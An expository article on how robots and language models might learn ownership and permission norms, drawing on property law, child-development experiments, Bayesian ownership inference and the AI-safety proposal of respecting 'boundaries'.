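# How robots and language models learn ownership, permission and property norms

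## What ownership is and what a machine has to learn about it

Ownership is a socially recognised relation between an agent and a thing. It gives the agent the right to use the thing, exclude others from it, let others use it and transfer it to somebody else. Adults keep track of such relations all day, mostly without effort. Preschoolers already infer an owner from who had the thing first, as Xiao, Wu and colleagues recount in *Who Owns That?* (2026). Machines that tidy rooms, edit files or spend money need some version of the same knowledge. Researchers have built robots that work out who owns what and which uses the owner allows. They have also tested whether language models, the programs behind chatbots and many software agents, judge ownership as people do and act on those judgements.

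Suppose a cleaning robot enters an office in the evening and finds a mug, a soda can and a photograph on a desk. It should leave the photograph where it is, and throw the can away if it is empty but leave it if it is unopened. It might wash the mug, but should not discard it. In *That's Mine! Learning Ownership Relations and Norms for Robots*, Tan, Brawer and Scassellati (2018) use the can and the photograph to make the point that a robot has to get such cases right even though nobody can list the permissions for every possible object. A better camera would not solve this, because a cherished photograph and an unwanted print can look the same, and Ann can sell her mug to Ben without the mug moving or changing.

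### Owning, holding and being allowed

Possession is physical or practical control of a thing, with or without ownership. Permission allows a particular act on a particular thing and must come from someone entitled to give it. Ann still owns her mug even as the people who possess it or have permission to use it change.

| What has happened | Who owns the mug | Who has it | Who may drink from it now |
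|---|---|---|---|
| Ann is drinking her coffee | Ann | Ann | Ann |
| Ann has lent it to Ben for the afternoon | Ann | Ben | Ben |
| Ben took it from her desk without asking | Ann | Ben | Ann |
| It stands on Ben's shelf, and Ann has told Carla to help herself | Ann | Ben | Ann and Carla |

A robot carrying a mug to the sink has possession of it. The robot probably has permission to wash the mug, but it has no permission to throw it out. Permission depends on the act as well as the object, so a memory entry that read "mug: allowed" would leave out necessary information.

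Borrowing is taking temporary possession of a thing with the owner's permission and a duty to return it. Trespass is interfering with someone's exclusive possession without permission, such as by walking into Ann's office uninvited or damaging her things. The *Theft Act 1968*, as enacted for England and Wales, defined theft as dishonestly appropriating property belonging to another with the intention of permanently depriving the other of it. To "appropriate" is to assume the rights of an owner. Under the Act, property also counts as belonging to whoever has possession or control of it, so a person who snatches the borrowed mug from Ben steals from Ben, even though Ann owns it.

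Some of the Act's exceptions matter for a robot. A taker is not dishonest if he believes that the owner would consent if she knew of the taking and its circumstances, or that reasonable steps would not find the owner. Much everyday permission is guessed in this way. For example, the cleaner assumes that Ann likes her mug washed, although nobody has said so. Theft also requires intention, so the concept is too narrow for the robot's purposes. If the robot bins the mug by mistake, it has not committed theft, but it has still deprived Ann of her mug.

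Unattended objects are harder to judge. American common law sorts them by what the absent owner did and meant, and the Arkansas Court of Appeals' *Franks v. Pritchett* (2004) sets out the main categories. Property is abandoned when its owner has thrown it away or willingly given it up, like the empty can, and a finder may keep it. It is lost when the owner parted with it through carelessness and does not know where it is, like a photograph that slipped behind a radiator. The finder has a better claim to it than anyone except the owner. It is mislaid when the owner put it somewhere on purpose and forgot it, like a photograph in a meeting-room drawer, and the finder must hand it to the owner of the premises, who keeps it for the real owner.

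The case concerned $14,200 in cash that a guest, Alex Franks, found in a hotel dresser drawer, in plain view and tightly wrapped in masking tape. Four judges held that the money was mislaid, because someone had evidently placed it there, and left it with the hotel's owners. The trial judge had remarked that the same money on the floor could have counted as lost. Two judges dissented, arguing that nobody forgets that much cash where the next person is certain to find it, so the owner must have abandoned it. In the Iowa Supreme Court's *Benjamin v. Lindner Aviation* (1995), the money, over $18,000, was inside an aircraft wing behind a panel with rusted screws, and the judges again disagreed over whether it was mislaid or abandoned. The majority thought it was mislaid and awarded it to the bank that owned the plane rather than to the owner of the hangar, reasoning that an owner returning for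 the money would look for the plane.

These judges had a full record and time to think, and they still disagreed about what an unknown person had in mind. Like them, a cleaning robot would have to infer a person's intentions from where a thing lies and how it got there. The rule for mislaid property helps somewhat, since a finder can follow it without knowing who the owner is.

### A bundle of rights

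Even if the robot's label for the mug, "owner: Ann", is correct, the label does not determine what the robot may do with the mug.

Ownership is now usually seen as a bundle of rights whose contents vary from case to case, an analysis associated with A. M. Honoré's 1961 essay "Ownership". The eighteenth-century jurist William Blackstone had a simpler view, on which Ann's word would decide everything. *Notes to Property and Ownership* (Waldron and Penner, 2026) quotes his description of property as a "sole and despotic dominion" over external things. To describe what is in the bundle, lawyers use distinctions from the American jurist Wesley Hohfeld. A liberty is the absence of a duty not to do something. A claim right is matched by a duty on other people. A power is an ability to change people's rights and duties.

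The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Property and Ownership* (2004), in its 2026 revision, describes the typical title to a tangible thing in these terms. For the mug it comes to this:

1. Ann has a liberty to use the mug, within the general rules of conduct (she may not hit Ben with it).
2. She has a right to exclusive possession, and everybody else has a duty not to take the mug or interfere with it.
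3. She has a power to license others to do what would otherwise be a trespass, as when she lets Carla drink from it.
4. She has a power to transfer the title to someone else.

Every item on this list can vary while the same person is still called the owner. Ann may have given permission to Carla but not to Ben. The owner of a historic building may be free to run it as a shop or a hotel but have no right to knock it down. A landowner may have granted a neighbour a right of way, in which case the neighbour can cross the land even if the owner now objects, and anyone who buys the land must allow it too. Some jurists have concluded from such cases that the word "owner" conveys no exact information about anyone's rights, and would drop it from technical legal language. The philosopher Gaus, in a passage reproduced in the blog post *11 fragmentation of ownership* (2020), argues more mildly that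 what matters is who holds which rights, and that calling someone the owner adds only an honorific.

Some theorists reject the bundle view. They hold that property is a substantial relation between a person and a thing, as ordinary speech suggests, and that dividing it into separate rights obscures why it matters. Others keep the bundle but treat one part as its core, either the right to exclude or the owner's authority to decide what happens with the thing. For a machine, the dispute is partly about defaults. "Leave other people's things alone" is a good default for a stranger passing through, and following it takes little more than the ownership label. But people have already let a cleaning robot in and asked it to handle their things, so most of its hard questions are about which acts that permission covers. To answer them, it needs to know the specific rights in the bundle.

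### Two learning problems

The robot therefore has to infer who owns a mug from evidence such as where it stands, who used it last and what people say about it. It also has to infer the norms that follow from ownership, which determine what the robot may do with the mug once it knows that Ann owns it.

One remark can bear on both problems. In an example from Tan and colleagues, a robot is about to take a mug to the sink when someone calls out, "Don't, that's Casey's!" The speaker conveys that the mug belongs to Casey and that the robot should therefore not pick it up, but does not say how widely this reason applies. It might apply to everything Casey owns, to everyone's belongings, or only to mugs that still have coffee in them.

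For the question of who owns what, the standard tool is Bayes' rule, a formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence. The prior is the probability given to a hypothesis before the evidence, and the posterior is its probability afterwards. Let the hypothesis be that some particular person owns the mug, as opposed to its being office stock, and let the evidence be that somebody stops the robot from throwing it away. Then

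P(owned | stopped) = P(stopped | owned) × P(owned) / P(stopped)

The posterior probability of a hypothesis is its prior probability multiplied by how likely the evidence would be if the hypothesis were true, divided by how likely the evidence was overall.

Suppose the prior probability that someone owns the mug is 0.3. People stop the robot from discarding the mug 90% of the time if it is owned, and 20% of the time if it is office stock. The overall chance of being stopped is then 0.9 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.41. After one interruption, the posterior probability that the mug has an owner is 0.27 / 0.41, or about 0.66, more than double the prior.

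An interruption is not evidence of ownership if the office forbids throwing out any crockery. People will then stop the robot 90% of the time whether or not the item has an owner, so the posterior stays at 0.3. Tan and colleagues include this condition in their version of the inference, in which a prohibition on discarding something points to an owner only if no other rule already forbids discarding it. The robot therefore can't learn norms and ownership separately. It needs to know the norms to infer ownership from an interruption, and it needs to know the owners to infer which norm the interruption enforced, so an error about either can lead to an error about the other.

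Even a correct posterior of 0.66 doesn't determine what the robot should do next. Washing the mug does little harm if the robot is wrong about it, but if the robot throws the mug away, Ann cannot get it back.

### Respecting boundaries instead of learning all values

Ownership is also relevant to a proposal in AI safety. Under this proposal, a powerful AI would learn other people's boundaries, meaning the limits around what belongs to them, and would not cross those boundaries without consent. This is less demanding than the common goal of having the AI learn human values in full, which is hard partly because people disagree about them.

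The AI researcher Andrew Critch gave the idea of a boundary much of its current form. *«Boundaries», Part 1* (Critch, 2022) defines a boundary as a layer that physically or cognitively separates a living system from its environment. His examples include a cell membrane, a person's skin, the fence around a family's yard, a firewall around a local network and a national border. His argument starts from bargaining theory, where the best-known models assume that each party has a fixed outcome to fall back on if talks fail. In real life the other party can often spoil that outcome, for instance by making threats, so it is fixed only if something protects it. For many people that protection is a home they can go back to. A boundary can also have a protocol for crossing it, and Critch's example is asking permission before hugging one's boss. He thinks the risk of human extinction from AI depends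 very much on whether certain boundaries hold, including those of the body, the mind, physical territory and cyberspace.

David Dalrymple, who writes as davidad, made boundaries part of a plan for building safe AI. In a comment reprinted in *boundaries for formalizing an mvp morality*, a compilation by the writer Chris Lakin, he wrote that defending the boundaries of sentient beings is "nowhere near as ambitious or idiosyncratic" as human values. Defending them would serve as a minimal morality for the first powerful systems, leaving the rest of ethics for later. In *What does davidad want from «boundaries»?*, a February 2024 dialogue with Lakin, he agrees that finding and protecting the important boundaries would achieve much, but not all, of what safety requires. Clean air and water, for instance, would probably need separate rules.

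Dalrymple accepts that the plan leaves out some harms. Cancer grows inside a person's boundary, so an AI that only guarded boundaries could protect people from violence and pandemics but would do nothing about tumours. The plan also needs an account of consent. In Dalrymple's example, an overzealous guardian of boundaries would stop a surgeon from cutting into a patient who had asked for the operation. In the office, a robot that refused to touch Ann's mug after she asked it to wash it would likewise be protecting a boundary to no purpose.

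The most important objection for property is that someone must still say where the boundaries lie. Skin is a visible boundary, but only a social norm protects a mug on a colleague's desk, and Critch says explicitly that he does not mean just an arbitrary constraint or social norm. In a reply to Lakin and davidad, a commenter called miyazono wrote that boundaries might formalise property rights, but that culture, local law and custom constrain those rights first and vary widely. The boundaries of bodies are disputed too. The same commenter asks how much of a toxin one person may give another before it is a violation, given that everybody breathes out carbon dioxide. Specialists have not agreed on the abstract notion either. Topos Institute's *Ontological Commitments for Boundaries* (2024) describes a workshop on the mathematics of boundaries where participants had each made different assumptions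 about what they were discussing, so conversations kept turning into negotiations over what words mean.

This seems to rule out reading property lines off the physical world. It is less damaging to the proposal as a whole, because people mostly agree about whose mug it is, and a machine might learn the lines from them. The same commenter saw an advantage in this, since designers could build systems to match the boundaries that the law already protects. But safety would then depend on how good the learned concept of ownership is, and that concept would have to pass four tests to serve as a boundary.

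1. It matches people's judgments. Where people agree that the mug is Ann's, the machine should too. Disputes are harder to score, since there may be no single answer to match: when Xiao and colleagues put 42 competing claims to 108 people in China, the participants converged on one shared judgment in only 18. In the others a good concept would register that people are divided.

2. It holds under rewording and pressure. "Clear the desk" and "throw out Ann's mug" can describe the same act, and a user in a hurry may insist that Ann won't mind. The verdict should change if Ann really has given permission. It should not change because somebody phrased the request differently or asked a third time.

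3. It governs action. A language model might answer correctly that a robot may not discard Ann's mug and then, when it controls the robot and has a desk to clear, discard it. The difference between what a model says should be done and what it does when it carries out the task itself is the judgment-to-action gap. Ann's mug is safe only if the gap is small.

4. It carries over to new kinds of things. A mug has a clear edge, and two people cannot drink from it separately at the same moment. Most parcels of land have edges only because people maintain them, a bank balance cannot be touched at all, and a copied file is still there for its owner to use. A machine that learned about ownership from objects on desks would have to work out what taking, damaging and borrowing amount to in each of these cases.

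## How children work out who owns something

Psychologists have studied mostly preschool children to learn how people infer ownership. They act out short stories with dolls or show pictures, then ask the child whose toy it is. Few children of that age know any property law. Children also make mistakes that adults don't, and the pattern of these mistakes often reveals the rule they are using. A machine that learns about ownership could learn the same faulty rules.

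### Who had it first

Friedman and Neary (2008), in *Determining who owns what*, proposed that people often decide who owns an object using a rule of thumb called first possession, which treats the first person to possess it as its owner, even if others possess it later. They told three- and four-year-olds about two characters who played with the same toy, one after the other, and asked whose toy it was. Both age groups favoured the character who had it first. Li, Ni and colleagues (2021), in *Chinese preschoolers' ownership reasoning based on first possession heuristic*, told three- to six-year-olds stories about newly discovered things that nobody had owned before. These children also relied on first possession when there was no other cue.

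Friedman and Neary point out in *First Possession Beyond the Law* that property law similarly gives the first possessor a stronger right to a thing than anyone else, and earlier possessors a stronger right than later ones. They word the psychological rule in terms of the first person *known* to possess the object, so a robot that follows it can identify the wrong owner. If Ann used her mug all morning and the robot first sees it in Ben's hand at noon, the robot would conclude that the mug is Ben's.

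If first possession were the only rule, ownership could also never change, so gifts test whether children use other rules too. Blake and Harris (2009), in *Children's understanding of ownership transfers*, acted out two stories for 179 children aged two to five. In one, a girl chooses a toy horse in her bedroom, wraps it and gives it to another girl at a birthday party. In the other, a boy brings a toy bus from his bedroom to the park and leaves it while he gets a drink of water, and another boy takes it. After each story the children said whose toy it was now, who could take it home, and whether the second character had to give it back.

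All four age groups did better than chance on the theft questions. On the gift questions, two-year-olds did worse than chance because they kept saying the toy belonged to the giver. Three-year-olds were at chance, and four- and five-year-olds did better. Half of the two-year-olds chose the first owner on at least five of the six questions, which a child answering at random would do only about one time in ten. A child who always chooses the first owner gets every theft question right and every gift question wrong, so the two-year-olds' good score on the theft questions is weak evidence that they understood theft.

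The wording of one question may explain some of the children's trouble with gifts. When the experimenter asked whether the toy had to go back, 88% of two-year-olds and 58% of three-year-olds answered yes in both stories. When that question was left out of the scoring, three-year-olds did better than chance on the gift story as well, but two-year-olds still did not.

Friedman and Neary had earlier found that three- and four-year-olds were likely to name the recipient as the owner when a present was visibly inside a wrapped box. Blake and Harris suggest that their results differed because they told children whose bedroom the toy came from, whereas the earlier stories named no original owner. A child who doesn't know where a wrapped box came from might think it had always belonged to the birthday child, and so that nothing had been transferred.

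In a second experiment, Blake and Harris told 96 children similar stories about adults and household things such as a lamp and a blanket. Five-year-olds again distinguished the gift from the theft. Four-year-olds no longer did better than chance on the theft, and a third of them said in both stories that the object belonged to whoever ended up with it. Blake and Harris suggest that children have seen other children punished for taking things but have rarely seen adults punished for it. They also warn that the adult stories differed from the earlier ones in other ways. If their suggestion is right, the four-year-olds judged the same act differently depending on who did it, and such an unstable concept of ownership would be a poor guide to what someone may take.

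Blake and Harris conclude that children have a mature understanding of transfers of ownership by age five. This may be true only of simple transfers such as birthday presents. Noles and Keil, in *Exploring the first possessor bias in children*, tested children aged seven to ten on a broader range of transfers, and the seven- and eight-year-olds still showed a bias towards the first possessor.

### What people say and what they allow

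Children often learn who owns a toy by being told. In *Possession is not always the law*, Blake, Ganea and Harris (2012) studied such statements in three experiments with 391 children aged two and a half to six. In the first, a toy lay between two dolls, and either the experimenter named its owner ("That's Sally's ball") or one of the dolls claimed it. Every age group picked the right owner more often than expected by chance.

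In the second experiment, with 228 children, the statement conflicted with possession. Billy played with the ball, but the experimenter said it was Sally's. Two- and three-year-olds were now at chance, while four- and five-year-olds mostly followed the experimenter's statement. In the third experiment, Sally claimed the ball herself, and Billy, who had it, just said it was a nice ball. Only the five-year-olds did better than chance.

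The table shows how many children followed each rule fairly consistently. The first two columns of figures come from Blake and Harris. The last two combine the two conflict experiments by Blake and colleagues and count children who gave the same kind of answer to at least three of four questions.

| Age | Sided with the first owner in both gift and theft (child dolls) | Same, with adult dolls | Followed the statement | Followed the visible holder |
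|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 44% | 21% | 31% |
| 3 | 29% | 39% | 36% | 28% |
| 4 | 15% | 19% | 54% | 24% |
| 5 | 8% | 8% | 81% | 4% |

The youngest children seem to have a bias towards first possessors, but there is little sign that they trust possession over what people tell them. A child who answered each of the four questions by tossing a coin would land in the "statement" column 31% of the time and in the "holder" column just as often, and the figures for two- and three-year-olds are not far from that. The last column is therefore weak evidence of a rule that younger children follow and then drop.

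Nobody in these stories disputes the claim (Billy never says the ball is his), so the experiments measure how far children trust an unopposed statement. Judging such a statement is easier than deciding between two people who both say "mine".

A person can also reveal ownership by deciding who may use a thing, a cue known as control of permission. Psychologists told preschoolers about one character who granted or denied another permission to use an object. Four- and five-year-olds judged that the character who controlled permission owned the object, but three-year-olds did not. In a follow-up, older three-year-olds picked a character as the owner if that character stopped another from using the object by refusing permission, but not if the character did so in another way. Younger three-year-olds chose at chance.

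This cue can mislead when one person speaks up for another. If a passer-by says "Don't, that's Casey's!", a robot that infers ownership only from who controls permission would take the passer-by for the owner. It would have to use the meaning of the words to identify Casey.

### Work and territory

Working on somebody else's material can also change who people think owns it. Kanngiesser, Gjersoe and Hood tested this in *The effect of creative labor on property ownership transfer* (2010). An experimenter and a participant, either a preschooler or an adult, borrowed modelling-clay objects from each other and moulded them into new ones. Participants were more likely to say the borrower now owned the object when the borrower had made it into something new than when the borrower had only held it or changed it slightly.

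The effect was stronger in preschoolers than in adults, and the time spent on the work made no difference. The work itself mattered more than whether it turned the object into a different kind of thing. The Association for Psychological Science's *An intuitive sense of property* reports that turning a clay duck into a different duck was enough to produce the effect, though the effect was somewhat stronger when the duck became an elephant.

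The lender had the clay first, so first possession and labour suggested different owners. The same person can give each cue more or less weight in different cases, depending partly on the material. In *Not by labor alone*, adults judged disputes between the owner of some materials and an artist who had used them, and they were more likely to give the work to the artist when the materials were cheap.

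Possession, permission and labour help little in working out who owns an object that is lying about when nobody knows who has touched it. *The Development of Territory-Based Inferences of Ownership* (Goulding and Friedman, 2018) argues that territory can help in these cases. Someone who knows whose yard it is doesn't have to learn the owner of every object in it. The paper reports six experiments with 504 children aged three to five.

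In the first experiment, 28 three-year-olds saw a picture of a man called Ben in front of his house, with a neighbour's house across the road. Each lawn had a chair, a lawnmower, a tree and some flowers. The children said that Ben owned the things on his own lawn in 91% of their answers, and denied that he owned the neighbour's in 65%. They might have been choosing whatever was close to Ben, so Goulding and Friedman showed 28 other children Ben visiting the neighbour. These children still said that he owned the things on his own lawn in 92% of answers, but their answers about the things around him on the neighbour's lawn were at chance.

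Children may think that a landowner owns an object on his land even if he did nothing to get it. In another experiment, seeds blew onto both lawns while Ben was away and grew into plants, and children were more likely to say that he owned the plants on his side. They were no more likely to say that he *liked* those plants, so they were not simply answering yes to any question about plants on his lawn. Four- and five-year-olds also said that Ben owned a diamond buried under his grass that he did not know about, though somewhat less often than they said he owned things he knew about.

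Older children also considered where an object had come from. Goulding and Friedman had a dog carry objects between a man's yard and a woman's yard. Four-year-olds assigned the object to the owner of the yard it came from in 76% of their answers, and five-year-olds did so in 91%. Three-year-olds assigned it to the owner of the yard where it ended up in 60% of theirs. When the dog brought something to Ben's lawn from "far away", five-year-olds mostly denied that it was Ben's, as if they assumed it already had an owner, while four-year-olds answered at chance.

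Goulding and Friedman think that children may reason about bedrooms, seats at school and pockets in the same way as yards, but they did not test this. The same might be true of office desks. A robot with a three-year-old's rule would treat Ann's mug as Ben's as soon as somebody put it on his desk. Goulding and Friedman also note that when someone finds a valuable thing, adults usually side with the owner of the place where it was found, but make an exception for public spaces such as shops. A shared office kitchen would presumably be a similar case.

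### What owners may do and others may not

Two-year-olds protest when somebody takes their things, but that may only mean that they want them back. Objections on somebody else's behalf are better evidence that a child has grasped a rule. *Ownership Rights*, by Nancekivell, Millar and colleagues, reports that children uphold other people's ownership rights from the age of three, citing experiments by Rossano, Rakoczy and Tomasello, among others. *Because it's hers* recounts that children of three and four also defend an owner's right to share a thing or let others use it, so their rule already allows for permission.

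*Kids own up to ownership*, in Science News, covers a study of 40 preschoolers in which Friedman and Neary found that four- and five-year-olds gave much more weight than adults did to an owner's rights, for instance over a crayon. Friedman suggested that parents may have less need to teach children to respect ownership than to teach them when to disregard it, such as when another child wants to borrow a toy.

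Which rights children think an owner has is a separate question. On a common account, which Nancekivell and colleagues trace to the philosopher Frank Snare, owners have the right to use a thing, exclude others from it and transfer it. In *Mine, yours, no one's*, Nancekivell and Friedman (2014) tested whether preschoolers recognize the first two. They showed children an object and a person and asked for all the ways the person could use the object. Children listed many uses when the object belonged to the person but few when it belonged to someone else, and in that case they typically said the person should give it back.

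That result could mean children think owners have a right to use their things, or that owners have a right to stop others from using them, so a second experiment added an object that belonged to nobody. If children think ownership adds a right to use, they should list more uses for a person's own object than for an ownerless one. They listed many uses for both, and fewer only when the object belonged to someone else. Many children added that using other people's things was forbidden, although the experimenters had asked only what the person could do.

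Nancekivell and colleagues take this as evidence that children see ownership mainly as the right to exclude others, perhaps even as that single right. The single-right conclusion seems premature. People can also use things that nobody owns, so a list of possible uses may be a poor way to detect a right to use one's own property. Neither experiment tested transfer, and five-year-olds accept that a gift changes the owner. But the finding supports jurists who put the right to exclude at the core of the bundle of rights that makes up ownership, and it is encouraging for anyone who would give a robot "leave other people's things alone" as its first rule.

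Children also seem to judge belongings and bodies by similar principles. In a study that Nancekivell and colleagues describe, four-year-olds and adults judged a boy's harmless acts, such as combing his own hair or the hair of a girl's doll. If the girl approved, participants always found the act acceptable. If she disapproved, they found it less acceptable for him to act on her body or property than on his own body or property. In three further studies, children from the age of four were more likely to require permission for touching or moving something than for drawing it or thinking about it, whether it was part of someone's body or their property.

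In their judgments, these children treated the boundary around a doll much like the boundary around a person. Critch's definition of boundaries separates skin from mere social norms, which is reasonable for physics but doesn't match how these children judged.

### A theory of ownership or two simpler systems

In 2019 Nancekivell, Friedman and the psychologist Susan Gelman proposed that people have a naive theory of ownership, meaning a connected set of everyday beliefs about something nobody can observe, which they use to explain and predict what they do observe. On this view, children treat first possession, gifts and territory as evidence of who the owner is, and work out from that who may do what. They therefore need not have a separate rule for each kind of evidence.

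Some of the evidence fits this well. In *First possession, history, and young children's ownership judgments*, Friedman, van de Vondervoort and colleagues found that children favour the first user of an object because they are reasoning about its past, not because they infer ownership directly from first possession. The five-year-olds who thought a thing from far away must belong to somebody were likewise inferring a history that no one had told them. Preschoolers also mention ownership when they explain why using something is or isn't acceptable, and they do so more widely as they get older, according to *Because it's hers*.

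Boyer (2022), in *Ownership psychology as a cognitive adaptation*, objects that a mental theory of this kind assumes notions of possession and ownership that themselves need explaining. His own minimalist model has two cognitive systems, one for competition over resources, which occurs in many species, and one for mutually beneficial cooperation, such as sharing and trade. Each system responds to particular cues, and together they produce intuitions such as "this is hers". Because neither system is specific to ownership, they can also explain why a passenger seems to have a claim to her seat on the bus, though hardly anyone would say she owns it.

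Children's early attachment to first possessors could come from Boyer's first system, but the animal evidence for this is mixed. Blake and Harris mention signs of respect for first possession in species as distant from humans as butterflies, but note that dominance overrides it among humans' closer primate relatives. They therefore advise caution about evolutionary explanations.

The journal published 31 commentaries on Boyer's article. One called the model compelling but doubted that two simple systems could explain how ownership concepts develop or why people care so much about an object's history. Another argued that people extend their sense of owning their bodies to their belongings, and that Boyer had left this out. The parallel between hair and dolls gives some support to this argument. Other commentators argued that reciprocal contracts explain the moral side of ownership better than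 competition does, or stressed that institutions, as well as intuitions, shape behaviour. Boyer's response, *Ownership psychology, its antecedents and consequences* (2023), restates the model and discusses how it relates to social norms and legal institutions.

Most of the child experiments predate both proposals, so it isn't surprising that the results don't show which is right. The objection about history seems the most serious for Boyer. A cue in the scene can trigger an intuition directly, but the ball on the lawn looks the same whether or not a dog carried it there, so the child must at least remember where it was before.

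Experience may explain the change between ages three and five better than either account does. Blake and colleagues found that it made no difference whether children heard the statement before or after they saw Billy with the ball. This counts against one explanation they considered, that younger children simply fail to update a first impression. They think it more likely that children learn outside the home to rely on what people say about ownership. Home may be a poor place to learn this. In one set of family observations that Blake and Harris cite, parents who intervened in quarrels between a two-year-old and a four-year-old backed the first possessor and the current one about equally often.

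### What a computational model would have to reproduce

In the gift story and the theft story, one character has the toy first and another has it last. No model that looks only at who held the toy, and in what order, can tell the stories apart. It has to keep a record of the present owner and know which events change that record. For a five-year-old, the experiments suggest something like the following rules:

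1. With no other information, enter the first known possessor, or the owner of the place where the thing lies.
2. If somebody names the owner and nobody objects, enter that person.
3. Leave the entry alone when someone takes the thing without permission or a dog carries it next door.
4. Change the entry when the recorded owner gives the thing away.
5. Move ownership towards the maker when someone turns borrowed material into something new.

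The adult results suggest that the last rule should apply less strongly to valuable material. A model would also need a rule for how the entry affects behaviour, so that a person who isn't the owner needs permission to use the thing.

The experiments show which cue takes priority only for certain pairs. By the age of five, children give more weight to a statement about who owns a thing than to who possesses it, and more weight to where it came from than to where it is now. None of these experiments shows what a child would conclude if one person refused permission and somebody else named a different owner, or if a stranger made a sculpture out of clay from Ben's yard. Xiao and colleagues drew on research on gifts, labour and territory to write their 42 disputes, in which such grounds for ownership conflict.

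Bayes' rule can represent the change with age. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a child starts with even odds between Billy and Sally, and that seeing Billy with the ball multiplies the odds in his favour by 3. If a three-year-old gives equal weight to a statement that the ball is Sally's, the two cues cancel and the probability that it is hers is 0.5. If the statement names Billy instead, the odds become 9 to 1 in his favour, a probability of 0.9. Blake and colleagues found roughly this pattern, with younger children at chance when the cues conflicted and well above chance when they agreed. A child who ignored the story would have been at chance both times.

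If the statement multiplies the odds by 60 for a five-year-old, the probability that Sally is the owner in the conflict case is 20/21, or about 0.95, and possession hardly matters any more. The child still believes that holding a thing is evidence of owning it, but now trusts what people say far more. A model could start with a larger weight on statements or learn one from how often such statements turn out to be true, but only learning it would explain why children change.

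Younger children's errors are useful for testing a robot, even though it needs to reach adult judgments and doesn't have to make a three-year-old's mistakes first. A system that gets thefts right and gifts wrong is probably treating the first possessor as the owner. One that gets gifts right and thefts wrong is probably treating whoever has the object now as the owner. A robot that kept returning a mug to Ann after she had given it to Ben could still get a perfect score on a test made up only of thefts.

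## Inferring an owner from an object's history

Five-year-olds seem to keep a record of who owns a toy and to change it only after certain events. A robot can keep such a record as probabilities. It cannot observe who owns a mug, so it treats the owner as a hidden variable, which it estimates from what it can observe. Who owns the mug depends on events such as a gift or a theft. The robot usually misses these events, so it has to judge which ones are likely to have happened from later scenes, such as Ben drinking from the mug.

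### A small model of one mug

Ann was the first person known to hold the mug, so the robot records her as the mug's owner. Later the robot starts to see Ben with the mug. For now there are only two possible explanations. Either Ann gave Ben the mug, or he sometimes borrows it. The numbers in this example are made up.

1. The prior probability that Ann gave Ben the mug is 0.1, which leaves 0.9 for borrowing.
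2. On a given day, the robot sees Ben with the mug with probability 0.8 if he owns it and 0.2 if he borrows it.
3. After one sighting, Bayes' rule gives

P(Ben owns it | one sighting) = 0.8 × 0.1 / (0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.9) = 0.08 / 0.26 ≈ 0.31

The odds that Ben owns the mug start at 1 to 9, and each sighting multiplies them by 0.8/0.2 = 4. They are 16 to 9 after two sightings and 64 to 9 after three, so the posterior rises to 0.64 and then 0.88.

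Ben then asks Ann whether he may use the mug. An owner would ask this with probability 0.05 and a borrower with probability 0.5, so the request divides the odds that Ben owns the mug by ten. The odds are now 6.4 to 9, a posterior probability of 0.42, which is lower than after the second sighting.

The calculation treats each sighting as independent evidence. If Ben borrowed the mug on Monday for the whole week, seeing him with it on Tuesday and Wednesday adds almost nothing, and 0.88 is too high. The model also assumes that any gift happened before the robot started watching, so the order of the evidence doesn't matter. But Ann might answer Ben's request by telling him to keep the mug. To allow for this, the model needs a small chance of a transfer each day, which would make it a hidden Markov model. A week of sightings after the request would then count for more than a week before it.

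### Gifts, thefts and valid transfers

Now suppose that Ben may have stolen the mug, and that theft has a prior of 0.02, subtracted from the prior for borrowing. A thief keeps an object much as an owner does, so the robot would again see Ben with the mug on 80% of days.

| Evidence so far | Gift | Loan | Theft |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.10 | 0.88 | 0.02 |
| Three sightings | 0.75 | 0.10 | 0.15 |
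| Ben then drinks from it in front of Ann, who doesn't object | 0.87 | 0.12 | 0.01 |

Three sightings make a loan unlikely, but a gift is still five times as probable as a theft, as it was at the start. More sightings would not change this ratio, because each one is equally probable after a gift and after a theft. The scene in front of Ann does change it, because the last row assumes that this scene has probability 0.6 after a gift or a loan and 0.05 after a theft.

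To infer who owns the mug, the robot needs norms of valid transfer as well as a record of the mug's movements. Even a complete film of those movements would not be enough, just as the order of holders was not enough in the children's gift and theft stories. The rules that five-year-olds seem to follow would cover most cases, but the robot should also know that a loan does not change the owner, and that a gift does so only if the giver owned the thing and meant to part with it.

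The condition on gifts matters when a thing changes hands more than once. If Ben stole Ann's mug and gives it to Carla for her birthday, Carla receives it like any other present, but under these norms Ann still owns it. A robot that was 75% sure Ben owned the mug should therefore be about 75% sure that Carla owns it now. It should adjust that figure if the gift is evidence about whether Ben owned the mug, since borrowers rarely give away what they have borrowed.

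### Making something from another person's material

Suppose instead that Ben moulds a mug out of Ann's clay while the robot watches. The robot already knows the mug's history, so more sightings won't help. It is uncertain about the norm that determines how much Ben's work should count against Ann's claim to the clay.

When people judge who owns an object, the weight they give to making it varies. Xiao and colleagues asked participants to divide 100 points between the person who supplied a material and the person who made something from it. The maker's average share was 43 points lower for a gold necklace than for a rabbit woven from grass. The two stories also differ in the product and the kind of work, so the value of the material may not explain the whole difference. Heintz, Blazsek and Kominsky report in *Who owns new creations?* that people give more weight to starting a creation than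 to finishing it. A model would therefore have to record who began the mug as well as who worked on it.

Such points are not probabilities, because seventy points for Ben might mean either that he has the better claim or that he and Ann both own the mug and he owns more of it. The mug model assumes a single owner, so its probabilities sum to one and it can represent joint ownership only as an extra hypothesis, "Ann and Ben together". Tan and colleagues instead store a separate probability for each person, so both probabilities can be high if Ann and Ben both claim the mug.

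### Whether people reason this way

In the mug model, the owner's intention distinguishes a gift from a theft, so anyone who reasons like the model has to guess what the owner intended. Blazsek and Heintz (2025), in *Is Mind-Reading Involved in Ownership Judgments?*, ran three online experiments with 1,246 participants to test whether adults do this. Each participant read a short story in which someone takes a cheap item, then said whether taking it was wrong and who owned it now.

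The first experiment varied where the item lay. In one story, a train passenger either gets off and leaves only a newspaper on the seat, or gets up and leaves all his belongings there with the newspaper. In another, a bowl of strawberries stands either in the middle of an office kitchen table beside the salt and pepper, or at the side of the table beside a phone. When the placement suggested that the previous holder had finished with the item, 70% of participants said the taker now owned it and 16% said taking it was wrong. When it suggested the opposite, 38% said the taker owned it and 70% said taking it was wrong. In the model's terms, people used the placement to infer what the previous holder intended, and used that intention to judge whether ownership had passed.

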